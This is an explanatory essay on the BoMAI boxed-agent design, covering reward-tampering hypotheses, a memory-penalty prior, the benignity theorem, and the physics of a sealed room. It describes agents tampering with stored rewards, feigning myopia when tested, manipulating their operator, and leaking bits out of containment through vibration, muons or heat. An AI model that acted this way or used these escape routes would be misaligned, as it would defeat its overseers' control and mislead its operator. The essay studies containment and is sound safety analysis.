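The operator enters each reward as a number, and the computer stores it. The agent can therefore hypothesize that its reward is the number the operator enters (the "entry hypothesis") or the number that ends up in the computer's memory (the "storage hypothesis"). As long as nobody has altered the memory, both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received.

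However, they recommend different plans. In an example with invented numbers, honest work earns 0.7 per step over a 10-step episode. The agent could instead spend the episode persuading the operator to have a technician overwrite the ten stored rewards with 1s the following week. The operator finds this less useful than honest work and gives only 0.5 per step.

| Plan | Reward under the entry hypothesis | Reward under the storage hypothesis |
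|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 7 | 7 |
| Persuasion, and the technician succeeds | 5 | 10 |
| Persuasion, and the technician fails | 5 | 5 |

The agent works honestly if the entry hypothesis ranks first, but if the storage hypothesis does, it prefers persuasion whenever it estimates that the technician has more than a 40% chance of success. Ending the episode when the door opens doesn't remove this preference, because under the storage hypothesis the rewards are not final at that point.

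More experience doesn't settle which hypothesis is right either. One hypothesis gains on another only when it gave a higher probability to what then happened, and these two give identical probabilities until someone tampers with the memory. Cohen pointed out in the forum discussion that a policy which never causes tampering is "plausible, even ideal". Under such a policy, the two hypotheses differ only in their "off-policy" predictions, meaning predictions about actions the agent doesn't take, so the agent never gets the evidence to distinguish them.

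Other hypotheses have the same structure. A commenter suggested that the agent might write something that led people outside to run many copies of it, with episode 117 going well for most of them, hoping that its own episode 117 was one of the good ones. Cohen agreed that one could construct such a world-model, with the reward being whatever a randomly chosen copy receives. He put it in the same category as the storage hypothesis because the operator would have to leave the room to make the copies. He added that the agent would rule it out if two copies ever received different observations or rewards. The designers therefore need a remedy that works against hypotheses of this kind in general, including ones they haven't thought of.

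### Freezing the outside world

Their remedy is to bias the agent from the start towards world-models in which the outside world stays fixed during an episode. An agent that believes this sees no point in trying to change the outside world.

In the design by Cohen and colleagues, each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a finite set of rules. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, so it can make probabilistic predictions. It writes the predicted observations and rewards on an output tape. It uses two more tapes for its working, one limited to $\ell$ cells and one unbounded.

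The machine starts in the phase between episodes, when it can use the unbounded tape and run for any length of time but can't write any output. When it moves on to the first action of an episode, it enters the episode phase, in which it must produce an observation and a reward after each action. It can't move along the unbounded tape during this phase, so it has only the $\ell$ cells of the bounded tape. After the last of the episode's $m$ actions, it returns to the phase between episodes.

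A truthful world-model can work within these limits. While the door is shut, it only has to track the room, which has a finite number of states, so the bounded tape is enough. Once the episode is over, it can take the operator's state on leaving and use the unbounded tape to compute everything that happens during the following week. It then writes the returning operator's state on the bounded tape for the next episode. The model can safely postpone this computation because the walls stop anything the operator says in the room from affecting the outside until the episode has ended.

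The storage hypothesis can't postpone modelling the outside world in this way. It has to output the reward for step 3 right after the action at step 3, but according to the hypothesis, that reward depends on what a technician does next week. The machine must therefore compute during the episode whether the operator will make the call, whether the technician will agree and what the memory will contain afterwards. It has to do this on the bounded tape, which already holds its model of the room.

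The unbounded tape is there for accuracy. Anything in the world may have changed the operator who returns for episode 6, and a world-model with only $\ell$ cells might not be able to represent all of those influences. Without the unbounded tape, the agent's hypotheses might not include the true world-model.

### What an extra cell costs

Limiting the tape doesn't favour frozen worlds by itself, because the agent considers machines with every value of $\ell$. In the conference version, the agent therefore gives each world-model a prior weight, its probability before any evidence, proportional to

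$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more each cell costs.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1/2 and the storage hypothesis needs 20 more cells than the entry hypothesis. All else being equal, it starts with a weight smaller by a factor of

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

or about a million. Evidence can cancel this. One bit of evidence for a hypothesis is an observation to which it gave twice the probability that its rival did, so 20 bits are enough to make up for the 20 cells. A hypothesis would collect that much by correctly predicting 20 coin tosses that its rival considered to be 50:50.

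| $\beta$ | Evidence that cancels 1 extra cell | Evidence that cancels 20 extra cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| 1/16 | 4 bits | 80 bits |
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 200 bits |

This penalty applies to each world-model only once, whereas evidence accumulates with every episode. A commenter pointed out that in the first version of the design, which penalised computing time instead of memory, the agent would therefore eventually settle on the most accurate world-model, however harsh the penalty. The same is true of the published version, and has to be, because otherwise the agent could never come to believe a truth that takes a lot of memory to represent.

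The penalty is therefore decisive only between hypotheses that predict equally well, like the two about reward. No evidence separates those two, so the entry hypothesis stays a million times more probable forever. If the storage hypothesis predicted better by even 0.01 bits per episode, it would overcome its disadvantage after 2,000 episodes.

A false hypothesis might predict better than the true one for a while by luck, but it can't keep doing so on average. A standard result in probability theory shows that if a hypothesis starts out a million times less probable than the true one, the chance that it ever becomes more probable than the true one is at most one in a million.

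Cohen and colleagues changed how they count memory in the journal version. A Turing machine can also store information in its internal state, the part of the machine that determines which rule it follows next. A machine with a million times as many states can remember about 20 more bits without using any more tape. They therefore define the space a world-model uses as

$$\text{Space} = \ell + \log_2 S$$

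where $S$ is the number of internal states, so that doubling the states costs as much as adding a cell. They also reduce the weight of machines with many states for a second reason, which is to favour simple algorithms. The conference version had left this part of the prior unspecified.

### The assumption and the theorem

The argument depends on dangerous world-models needing more memory, which the designers assume without proof. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that for any sufficiently small error $\varepsilon$, a world-model that is non-benign and accurate to within $\varepsilon$ uses more space than the true world-model, $\mu$. They assume this holds with probability 1, starting from any episode.

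Cohen and colleagues count a world-model as accurate only if the probability it gives to every possible future course of events, under the policy the agent actually follows, is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability. This standard is very strict. If a world-model gives a probability of 51% to something that really happens in half of all episodes, it is nearly right about any single episode. But over a long enough series the frequencies would almost certainly reveal the error, so by this measure the model is about as wrong as it could be. The assumption therefore has to hold only for world-models that, from some point onwards, make almost no mistakes about what happens under the agent's own policy. The measure ignores mistakes about actions the agent never takes.

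The definition of "benign" is looser. A benign world-model's rewards have to match a real-world quantity, or "feature", which can be any function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world, as long as the current episode's actions can't affect it by way of the outside world. Read literally, this allows contrived features. For example, a feature inside the room could be defined from what the agent had written, with random noise added to reproduce the odds of successful tampering. The storage hypothesis would match this feature and so count as benign. The definition excludes that hypothesis only if "feature" means something more natural, such as the number the operator typed.

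With the assumption in place, Cohen and colleagues prove the Eventual Benignity Theorem:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left(\text{from some episode on, the top-ranked world-model is always benign}\right) = 1$$

The proof combines three facts about the world-model at the top of the agent's ranking.

- From some episode on, it is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. This happens with probability 1, by an earlier result of Hutter's about learners that predict with their single most probable hypothesis, and it requires the truth to be among the hypotheses.
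- From some episode on, it uses no more space than the truth. The probability of this approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.
- If it is accurate and non-benign, it uses more space than the truth. This is the assumption.

Now take an episode late enough for the first two facts to hold, and suppose the top-ranked world-model is non-benign. It is accurate, so by the assumption it uses more space than the truth. This contradicts the second fact, so the top-ranked world-model must be benign.

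Only the second fact depends on $\beta$. To prove it, Cohen and colleagues treat all the world-models that use more space than the truth as one combined rival. As $\beta$ shrinks, their combined weight becomes tiny compared with the truth's. By the same limit on luck as before, if the truth starts with more than $c$ times the rival's weight, the chance that the rival keeps returning to the top forever is less than $1/c$.

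The penalty has to be strong enough to work even when the gap in memory is very small. The assumption requires only that a dangerous world-model use more space than a safe one, and the difference could be a single cell. With $\beta$ at 1/2, one extra cell makes a hypothesis only half as probable, which is hardly any protection. For one extra cell to make it a million times less probable, the designer would have to set $\beta$ to about one in a million.

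### A limit without a date

A harsh penalty also applies to the truth. To represent everything in the room, including the operator's brain, the true world-model may need an enormous number of cells, and until it has collected enough evidence a cruder one will outrank it. If the truth needs $\Delta$ more cells than a crude rival and gains $g$ bits of evidence on it per episode, the number of episodes before the truth overtakes it is roughly

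$$\frac{\Delta \log_2(1/\beta)}{g}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true model needs a trillion extra cells and gains 1,000 bits per episode. With $\beta$ at 1/2, it takes a billion episodes to catch up, or about 2.7 million years at one episode a day. With $\beta$ at one in a million, it takes about 20 times as long. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and strengthening its guarantee about the limit can increase the time needed to get there.

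Cohen accepted something similar about the earlier time penalty. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he wrote that on a human timescale BoMAI might never use a world-model that matches the true probabilities. It would use the best one available with modest computing power, which he thought would still make it practically intelligent. He suggested treating the best predictions possible with that computing power as the truth, so that the same theorems would apply to them and take effect much sooner. He called this argument "shady". Applying it to the published version would require a new assumption, that a dangerous world-model needs more memory than the best model available within the computing limit, and a model within that limit might leave out parts of the room.

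Nobody knows which value of $\beta$ to choose, either. In the same discussion, when the penalty still applied to time, Cohen proposed starting with a very harsh penalty and relaxing it gradually. With a very harsh penalty, the agent's world-model would produce random bits, which would be useless but not dangerous. A commenter replied that the builders would still have to know how far they could safely relax the penalty, because they might pass the safe range before they noticed. Cohen thought that if his reasoning about limited budgets failed, an agent with a safe penalty would be useless rather than dangerous. This leaves open whether any setting is both safe and useful.

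### The ten environments

The only measurements that bear on Space Requirements come from OpenAI Gym, where Cohen and colleagues found that larger tasks tended to have wider neural networks. This is the full set, with the task sizes as they list them.

| Task | Variables in the state | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
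| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The trend depends mostly on the two ends of the table. The five tasks with 6 to 11 variables have widths between 64 and 128 and show no clear increase with size. Even the two versions of LunarLander, which are the same size, have widths that differ by a factor of two.

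The choice of tasks was also limited. Cohen and colleagues left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of variables is then a poor measure of how large the environment is. They also left out several tasks for which no agent both used a neural network and scored above the median. They call the evidence preliminary and say they present it mostly to show that experiments can test the assumption. It does show that, but it gives little reason to believe the assumption, because a trend across ten unrelated tasks can't rule out a single exception.

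### Predicting an operator who thinks about tomorrow

The forum participants raised their objections before Cohen and colleagues introduced the memory penalty, so the objections concern the earlier assumptions. Several objections still matter for the new assumption.

One commenter argued that simulating the outside world might help the agent predict its reward, because the reward depends on the operator's mind, and a good way to understand a person is to work out what they will do after they leave. If so, an honest world-model would have as much use for the outside simulation as a dangerous one, and the dangerous one would need no extra resources to run it. David Krueger added that the operator thinks about what will happen after the episode when deciding how to reply, so a model of the operator seems to need to include those later events as well.

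Cohen replied that his argument allowed simulating the outside world to be somewhat useful, as long as a shorter computation could do the same job. The first commenter agreed that such a simulation was unlikely to be perfectly useful, but suggested that a general proof would need assumptions about physics. Krueger noted that a world-model could instead simulate the operator's brain in detail, and so include the operator's own beliefs about the future.

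Cohen's reply is easier to accept for memory than for time in one respect. The true world-model has to store the operator's idea of next week, which is far less detailed than next week itself, while a world-model that predicts successful tampering has to store some of the real events. However, memory can be reused and time can't, so the memory needed for the room and the memory needed for the outside add up only if the machine needs both at once. It probably does, since it has to remember the state of the room to continue the episode, but the assumption still has to rule out every way of sharing memory between the two.

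Krueger's objection is stronger for world-models that are only roughly accurate, the kind the agent would use for a very long time. A rough model of the outside world might take less memory than a detailed model of a person thinking about it. Cohen answered that the operator won't be imagining all the outside events that affect later episodes, so some of the outside simulation would be useless even in a rough world-model.

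### A world-model that misreports the alternatives

Another commenter described a world-model that accurately predicts the results of anything the mentor might do. For other actions, it is accurate only about the one it steers the agent towards, and it predicts falsely low rewards for the rest. The agent takes that action and receives the predicted reward, so it never discovers the false predictions. Such a world-model could steer the agent towards any action at least as good as the mentor's best, and it would use less computation because it wouldn't simulate the actions with false predictions.

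Cohen replied that if a world-model promotes actions because of what they would do outside the room, it has to compute those effects, and the assumption about useless computation rules out such a model. A world-model that promotes them for some other reason is benign, he said. He also pointed out that the time penalty counted only the computation for actions the agent took, so ignoring the alternatives would not reduce the penalty.

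This last point doesn't hold in the published version, where a world-model is penalized for the full length of its bounded tape, whichever actions the agent takes. The true world-model needs enough cells for the most demanding thing the agent could write, while the misreporting one needs only enough for the actions it promotes. The saving may be small, because the operator's brain takes up about as much memory whatever is on the screen. But the extra memory needed to choose actions for their outside effects might be small too, and Space Requirements is true only if that extra memory is always greater than the saving.

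### Simulated civilisations

Cohen awarded the largest prize in the discussion, $120, to Wei Dai for an argument about simulated aliens. A very short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. If these beings realised that someone might be using their universe as a world-model, they could work out how to predict the operator and do so accurately for many episodes. Once the agent relied on their predictions, they could change them to make the agent write something that served their purposes in our world.

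Cohen replied that such a world-model would be slower than one that ran the aliens' prediction method directly, so the time penalty would favour the direct version. Wei Dai answered that the direct version might be a much longer program. Paul Christiano gave an example in which the laws of physics take $n$ bits to specify and a fast, accurate approximation to them takes $N$ bits, a far larger number. A program that contains the approximation must be about $N$ bits long, but one that contains scientists needs only about $n$ bits, because they can discover the approximation themselves. Cohen countered that "do science" must be a shorter instruction than "do science, then betray whoever relies on you".

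They did not settle the question. Cohen thought there was about a one in five chance that goal-directed world-models would dominate the first version at some finite time, which he considered high enough to concede the point. He did think BoMAI had some protection because it uses a single world-model. If the agent averaged over its hypotheses, he would bet that a group of such civilisations with a combined weight of 1/10, or even 1/50, could take over the world. They can't join forces against BoMAI because only the top-ranked model has any influence ("if you're not first, you're last").

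The memory penalty changes this dispute but doesn't end it. The published prior doesn't penalise computation between episodes, when the machine has unlimited tape and time. A world-model could run its civilisation then, and the inhabitants could leave a compact prediction program on the bounded tape before each episode. Cohen's point about speed therefore no longer counts against them. The dispute now depends on whether their program, including the harmful part, can fit into as little memory as the true world-model. Space Requirements implies that an accurate one can't.

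A commenter in the discussion had raised the related possibility of penalising the size of the circuit needed for each prediction. A world-model could then do all its general reasoning in advance, and a civilisation might have no advantage over a direct method. The commenter called it an open question whether this would avoid every such problem. The question is also open for Cohen and colleagues' design, because they compare their prior to a problem about minimal circuit size.

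### If a trained system is not myopic

The discussion so far concerns the agent's beliefs. Its objective has not been in doubt, because BoMAI is myopic by construction. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* suggested that the system might feel rewarded now by knowing it would dominate the universe later, and so hide code in its answers to bring that about. Cohen replied that he could see no connection between this and the rule by which BoMAI selects actions. That is a good reply when the algorithm is fully specified, as BoMAI's is.

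That reply would not be a good one for a neural network trained to do the same job. Engineers adjust such a network until it earns high rewards, without specifying its goals. A network that cares only about the current episode and one that cares about its rewards over many episodes may behave identically throughout training. This resembles the memory-cell problem, except that the two hypotheses are now held by the engineers and are about the network's goals. A penalty on the memory of world-models doesn't help, because it affects what an agent believes will happen, not which outcomes it values.

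Even a perfect room wouldn't contain a far-sighted network, and the way engineers select networks could encourage far-sightedness. Suppose one network earns 80 in each of ten episodes. Another earns 75 in the first episode because it spends some of its effort on persuading the operator to arrange a more generous scoring system, and then earns 90 in each of the other nine. The totals are

$$10 \times 80 = 800 \quad \text{and} \quad 75 + 9 \times 90 = 885$$

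Engineers who kept the network with the higher total reward would choose the second, even though each reward was for a single episode. If they instead adjusted the network's behaviour in each episode using only that episode's reward, the first network's 80 in the opening episode would be higher than the second's 75, and training would discourage the sacrifice. This method removes one source of far-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the network's goals stop at the end of the episode.

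Engineers could test whether a system is myopic by offering it a large gain in the next episode in exchange for a small loss now. A system that accepts is not myopic. Refusal is weaker evidence of myopia, because a far-sighted system that recognised the test might refuse so that it isn't removed from the room.

Another option is to train only the world-model and write the planner by hand. The planner would then be myopic by construction, as BoMAI's is, and only the predictions would be uncertain. One commenter asked whether, if it is hard to give trained policies the right goals, it would be much easier with predictive models. The commenter would bet against that at even odds, but not at odds of 1:2. Cohen wasn't sure he had understood the question, but he supposed that unwanted goals were about equally likely either way, since a system that learns to imitate a policy is also learning to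 predict. If he is right, a hand-written planner could be perfectly myopic and still take its predictions from a trained network with goals of its own, much like the world-model that misreports the alternatives.

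## How the room is meant to stop every signal

Cohen and colleagues explain how to build the sealed room in an appendix to the conference paper and repeat the design almost unchanged in the journal version.

### From the glass outwards

The operator sits in an airtight glass box with nothing but their clothes. A concrete box surrounds the glass, with a gap in between. The computer and its screen are in the inner wall of the concrete, out of the operator's reach but visible through the glass.

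The gap is a near-vacuum, and because sound needs a material to travel through, very little of it crosses. The vacuum also helps detect a breach. If the operator breaks the glass or pushes something through it, air escapes into the gap and pressure sensors in the concrete register the change. The system then erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues still consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining or spaceflight.

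The danger depends on how often there are false alarms. Air pushes outwards on the glass with about ten tonnes per square metre, so the glass has to be thick and its seals very good. Concrete is porous and gives off water vapour in a vacuum, so the pressure would rise slowly even if the operator were loyal and sat still. The builders could line the concrete, or they could set the alarm to ignore slow changes, but then it would also ignore a slow leak.

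A second near-vacuum surrounds the inner concrete box, mainly because the equipment can hum and vibrate and sits on the far side of the first gap from the operator. An outer concrete box encloses this vacuum and holds back the atmosphere. A Faraday cage, a shell of conducting material that blocks radio waves, surrounds the outer box. Airtight doors lead through every layer.

A keyboard would need a cable through the glass, so the operator types by blocking laser beams. The lasers and their detectors are on the inner wall of the inner concrete box, and the beams pass through the glass within the operator's reach. Cohen's first sketch of the room, in the forum discussion, had a few dozen beams in a row, and he suggested that the operator might block two at once to press a key. Twelve beams would make 66 pairs, enough for the letters, the digits and 30 other characters. The operator enters rewards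 the same way.

Another beam serves as the button that opens the door. When the operator blocks it, the system disconnects the pressure sensors from the dynamite, lets air into the gaps and unlocks the doors. The computer has to fill in the zeros for the rest of the episode before the air enters, because the room is no longer soundproof once there is air in the gaps.

The alarm fits awkwardly with the claim that no information leaves while the door is closed, since people outside would notice an explosion. An eight-hour episode has 28,800 seconds, so an operator who chose the exact second at which to break the glass could send

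$$\log_2 28{,}800 \approx 14.8 \text{ bits}$$

The agent would gain nothing from this, because it would have no computer left to run on and no more reward to collect. But this is still a message, and a builder who took the requirement literally would have to count it.

### What the design assumes about physics and the body

Cohen and colleagues argue that the room works if three assumptions hold:

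- Information can cross space only by matter waves, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control their emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

"Matter waves" here means sound and other vibrations, although physicists normally use the term for the wavelike behaviour of particles. "Light" covers all electromagnetic radiation, including radio. The rest of the argument assumes these four carriers are the only ones, though whether that is true is a separate problem.

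The assumption about nuclear reactions limits how much energy the operator has to signal with. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, or 2.9 million joules over eight hours. Fusing the hydrogen in that adult's body would release roughly $5 \times 10^{15}$ joules, more than a billion times as much, and no wall could block a signal that strong.

The design needs the assumption about particles because a person's body is slightly radioactive. The body's potassium emits about 4,000 antineutrinos a second, which pass through glass, concrete and nearly everything else. An operator who could control the rate would have a transmitter that no wall could block. People can't change the rate of radioactive decay by using their muscles, so the assumption is safe. But the operator can still change where the particles come from by walking around.

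### The support under the glass box

Cohen and colleagues consider vibration by far the hardest of the four carriers to stop. Unless the whole apparatus is in orbit, something solid has to cross the gaps to hold up the glass box, and solids carry vibrations well. An operator could send a message by stamping on the floor in Morse code.

Their argument starts with energy. The operator can produce only so much energy during an episode, and the support can be built so that sending a message requires far more. They also argue that only a limited range of frequencies matters. Very slow vibrations can't carry much information before the episode ends, since a wave that takes eight hours to rise and fall does so only once. Very fast ones take more energy than the operator has. A solid also has an upper limit, around ten trillion vibrations per second, above which the wavelength would be shorter than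 the spacing of its atoms allows. The builders therefore have to deal only with the frequencies in between. This reasoning covers an operator who sends a few isolated thumps or tries to signal by sending a precise amount of heat down the support.

The support has two parts. The part next to the glass weakens the vibrations, and the part next to the inner concrete box adds random vibrations strong enough to mask any that remain.

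To weaken the vibrations, Cohen and colleagues suggest a method like the one used in noise-cancelling headphones. A sensor measures the vibration at one point on the support, and a device further along produces the opposite vibration to cancel it. This could work perfectly in an ideal support with no thickness, but in a real one the middle and the edges can move differently, so a single opposing vibration won't cancel all the movement. They therefore propose alternating the cancelling sections with sections that make the whole cross-section move together, which they call "longitudinal cohering". Any section much longer than it is wide does this.

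They call this part of the support an "interesting engineering problem" that they don't aim to solve rigorously. It is the least finished part of the design, and it has to deal with the most difficult carrier.

### How much information noise lets through

A patient listener can often recover a signal buried in noise. If the operator repeats a faint signal many times, the listener can average what arrives, and the random noise tends to cancel out while the signal remains.

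A formula named after Claude Shannon and Ralph Hartley gives the highest rate at which anyone can reliably send information through a noisy channel:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

$C$ is the rate in bits per second, $B$ is the bandwidth (the width of the available frequency range, in hertz), $S$ is the power of the signal that reaches the listener, and $N$ is the power of the noise. The formula applies to random noise that follows a bell curve.

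Suppose the support lets vibrations through in a band 1,000 hertz wide, and the noise is a thousand times as powerful as the operator's signal. (These numbers are invented, as Cohen and colleagues don't give any.) The rate is

$$1{,}000 \times \log_2(1.001) \approx 1.4 \text{ bits per second}$$

or about 5,200 bits an hour. At eight bits per character, that's 650 characters, enough for a short letter. The next table shows how the leak shrinks as the noise gets stronger.

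| Signal power divided by noise power | Highest rate over 1,000 hertz |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 million bits an hour |
| 0.001 | 5,200 bits an hour |
| 0.00001 | 52 bits an hour |
| 0.00000019 | 1 bit an hour |

To cut the leak to one bit an hour, the builders need a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 in 10 million. A lower ratio would reduce the leak further, but the formula gives a rate above zero as long as any signal reaches the listener. This is why Cohen and colleagues promise a limit of X bits rather than a perfect seal.

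The same formula shows why they care so much about energy. Since $\log_2(1+x)$ is never more than about $1.44x$, the number of bits that get out during an episode is at most

$$1.44 \times \frac{E}{N_0}$$

where $E$ is the total signal energy that reaches the listener and $N_0$ is the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. This limit doesn't depend on the bandwidth or on how cleverly the operator encodes the message. If the builders know the operator's energy, how much the support weakens it and how strong the noise is, they can calculate X.

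For instance, take an operator who puts 75 watts of muscle power into the support for eight hours, about what a labourer can keep up over a working day. That comes to around 2.2 million joules. Suppose the noise generator adds one microwatt per hertz. To keep the leak below one bit, no more than about 0.7 millionths of a joule can get through, so the support has to reduce the energy by a factor of

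$$\frac{2.2 \times 10^6}{0.7 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 3 \times 10^{12}$$

or 3 trillion. A cancelling device whose opposing vibration is accurate to within 1% leaves 1% of the movement, and therefore about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Three of these in a row would reduce the energy by a factor of a trillion, so four would be enough.

This makes the support look buildable, but a device can't cancel movements that are too small for its sensor to measure, so the fourth device might do much less than the first. The devices also measure what the operator is doing, and their power use varies with it, so the builders would have to seal them in as carefully as they seal in the operator.

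The listener must also be unable to predict the noise or measure it separately. A listener who knew the sequence that drove the generator, or who could place a second sensor where it picked up the noise without the operator's signal, could subtract the noise and recover much of the signal.

Neither version of the paper gives a value for X, and it would be hard to choose one without knowing who might be listening. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, and ten bits can pick one of 1,024 messages agreed in advance, each as long and detailed as the parties liked.

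The energy argument also limits only the signals the operator can send out. A helper outside has no such limit and could hit the outer wall with a sledgehammer. The noise might not hide a signal that strong, and a device designed to cancel vibrations from the glass wouldn't necessarily cancel those coming towards it. The agent gains only if its message gets out and a reply gets back in, so a room that blocked both would give it two barriers to overcome. In this design, the barrier to incoming messages is much weaker, so a determined helper could probably answer any message that got out.

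### Light, particles and gravity

Cohen and colleagues call the other ways of signalling "esoteric" and say they include them for completeness.

Concrete stops visible light, and the Faraday cage blocks other electromagnetic radiation "at the relevant frequencies". How the cage has to be built depends heavily on which frequencies those are. A radio wave at one billion hertz fades to about a third of its strength within two thousandths of a millimetre of copper. At one hertz, the same fading takes about 65 millimetres, so thin foil that blocks a phone signal would barely affect a magnetic field that changes once a second. A computer can produce a much stronger field of that kind than a person can.

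Gamma rays are also a form of light, and a Faraday cage doesn't stop them. The potassium in the operator's body emits a few hundred a second. Thick concrete absorbs most of them, but an operator who walked across the room would slightly change how many reached a detector on each side. Adding lead would absorb more of them.

The glass and the alarm are the main safeguards against packets of matter leaving the room. Anything large enough to make a hole in the glass lets air into the near-vacuum, which sets off the explosives. The design assumes that the operator can't control particles that pass through glass without making a hole. But the operator could block particles already passing through the room, and so send a signal by where they stand. Cohen and colleagues say that neutrinos and muons are the only naturally occurring particles that would pass through the box.

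It is reasonable to ignore neutrinos because they hardly interact with anything. According to Randall Munroe's book *What If?*, a typical person blocks one every few years. If "a few" means three, the operator would block a neutrino in about one of every 3,300 eight-hour episodes, and to receive a signal, someone outside would have to notice that it was missing.

Muons are a more serious possibility. They are heavier relatives of the electron, produced when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere, and around 10,000 a minute pass through each square metre of ground. Researchers have used them to find a hidden space inside the Great Pyramid. Suppose the operator, seen from above, covers a fifth of a square metre and stops 1% of the muons that hit them. About 120,000 muons would hit the operator in an hour, and a detector under that spot would count 1,200 fewer than if the operator stood elsewhere. The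 hourly count would vary by around 350 by chance, so the difference would be noticeable. With those figures, an operator could send roughly one bit an hour by choosing which side of the room to stand on.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the builders either cover the outer concrete with lead or accept the assumption that nobody will set up muon detectors around the box. The lead would have to be extremely thick, since a muon of average energy at sea level can get through more than two metres of it. Assuming there are no detectors is reasonable for a guarded site, but it depends on the people outside rather than on the walls. A builder who relied on it would need to keep searching the surroundings, including underground.

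Gravitational waves are ripples in space produced by moving masses. Cohen and colleagues say the waves from the operator's movements are far too weak to detect with any known materials. A detector would have to be long and unreasonably cold, but a wave from a nearby source weakens over the detector's length faster than the extra length helps. They add that nobody would have time to set one up before the episode ended, though a helper could do so in advance.

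The operator's gravitational waves are too weak to carry useful information out of the room, even without other protection. Someone waving their arms once a second emits at most around $10^{-46}$ watts of them. Even if the only noise were the heat of a detector at room temperature, the energy limit above would allow far less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit to escape over eight hours. In the forum discussion, Cohen guessed that ambient temperature would mask these waves, though he said he hadn't done the maths, and he seems to have been right. The ordinary gravitational pull of the operator's body also shifts as they move. It is vastly stronger than the waves, but it isn't on the list of carriers.

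### Air, power and heat

A critic in the forum discussion pointed out that the box contains useful tools besides the human and their clothes, including the computer, its power supply, and whatever cools the room, keeps the air fresh and handles input and output. If any of these were outside, information could escape through the connection to it. Even if they were buried in concrete, they would still have to be inside the vacuums.

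Cohen replied that the computer and its power supply are both in the inner concrete wall, between the two vacuums. He argued that a computer can't move matter except inside itself. It can still produce sound and light, which the outer vacuum and the Faraday cage are meant to block. The builders could also cap its power draw, which would limit the strength of any signal from it. The operator only blocks lasers and looks at a screen, so input and output need no other equipment. There would be no cooling, "except maybe some ice on the floor", and he thought the builders could allow an oxygen tank.

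The ice is easy to check. At 100 watts, the operator gives off

$$100 \times 8 \times 3{,}600 = 2{,}880{,}000 \text{ joules}$$

in eight hours. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334,000 joules, so this would melt

$$\frac{2{,}880{,}000}{334{,}000} \approx 8.6 \text{ kg}$$

of ice, or roughly a bucketful. Cooling one person for a working day is therefore not a problem, and the thick glass would absorb some of the heat anyway.

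Fresh air is a little harder to provide. The operator breathes out around 15 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. In a glass box that holds 10 cubic metres, the level would reach 1.2% after eight hours and average about 0.6%, slightly more than the usual workplace limit of 0.5%. Oxygen would still be plentiful at that point, so the operator would first need a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide, which can sit on the floor next to the ice.

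An oxygen tank would also weaken the argument about energy. A 10-litre tank at 200 times atmospheric pressure stores up to about a million joules, nearly half of what the labourer in the earlier example could produce in eight hours, and the operator could release it in seconds by opening the valve. Pure oxygen also makes clothes burn fiercely. All of this would still release far less energy than a nuclear reaction, so the builders could include it in their limit and add more noise. But they could no longer assume, as Cohen and colleagues do, that the glass box contains only a human and some clothes.

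Cohen's answer about the computer is less complete than his answer about the operator. The parts of the support that weaken and hide vibrations lie between the glass and the inner concrete box, so they do nothing about vibrations that start in the concrete. The inner concrete box also needs a solid support across the second gap, which would carry the computer's hum outwards unless the builders treated it the same way. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the box can be opaque "with respect to information about the operator's behavior". But computers can leak in ways that people can't, and because this one stores everything the operator types, a leak from its hardware would reveal the same information.

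The computer's heat is a bigger obstacle than the operator's. If the inner concrete box weighs 25 tonnes, a computer that uses 500 watts for eight hours would warm it by less than 1°C, and a 4-kilowatt-hour battery inside the box could power it. A computer that uses 100 kilowatts, as a single densely packed rack of AI processors can, would need 800 kilowatt-hours, about as much as ten electric cars store, and would heat the concrete by nearly 130°C. Unless the builders used much more concrete or much shorter episodes, they would have to run a cooling pipe through both vacuums, and the temperature of the water coming out would depend on what the computer was doing.

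## What changes when the operator serves the AI

The walls and alarms are there to stop an operator who is trying to help the AI. The operator may not have planned to help it before going in. BoMAI gets reward only when the operator enters a high number, so it learns to write whatever makes the operator do that. Sometimes this will be a good answer, but flattery or a moving appeal might work just as well.

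A commenter in the forum discussion expected a sufficiently powerful agent to manipulate the operator whenever it foresaw a reward below 1. If so, the setup would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Cohen agreed but thought manipulating someone would be pretty hard compared with other tasks. Wei Dai was less hopeful. He put the chance at more than 90% that, in a long enough conversation, hypnosis or something like it would be the best way to earn reward. For example, the agent could give answers that felt so insightful that the operator kept asking for more.

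He suggested limiting the number and length of the answers. An episode of 100 answers with 1,000 characters each comes to roughly 17,000 words, or more than an hour of reading. Five answers of 500 characters come to about 400 words, which leaves much less room for manipulation but is too short for most research proposals.

Choosing a trustworthy operator gives limited protection. Vetting can show that someone resists bribes and threats from other people, but BoMAI keeps a record of every reply and score from earlier episodes. After 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, it has 100,000 examples of what raised or lowered the scores this operator gave. The builders could rotate operators so that the agent had less data on each, but it would still learn what influences people in general.

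Once the AI has won the operator over, it can use anything the operator can do. The operator can stamp on the floor in a pattern, or give the AI full marks regardless of what the screen shows. The operator also decides when to press the button, so the button offers little protection if they want to keep talking to the AI.

### Three ways to serve the AI

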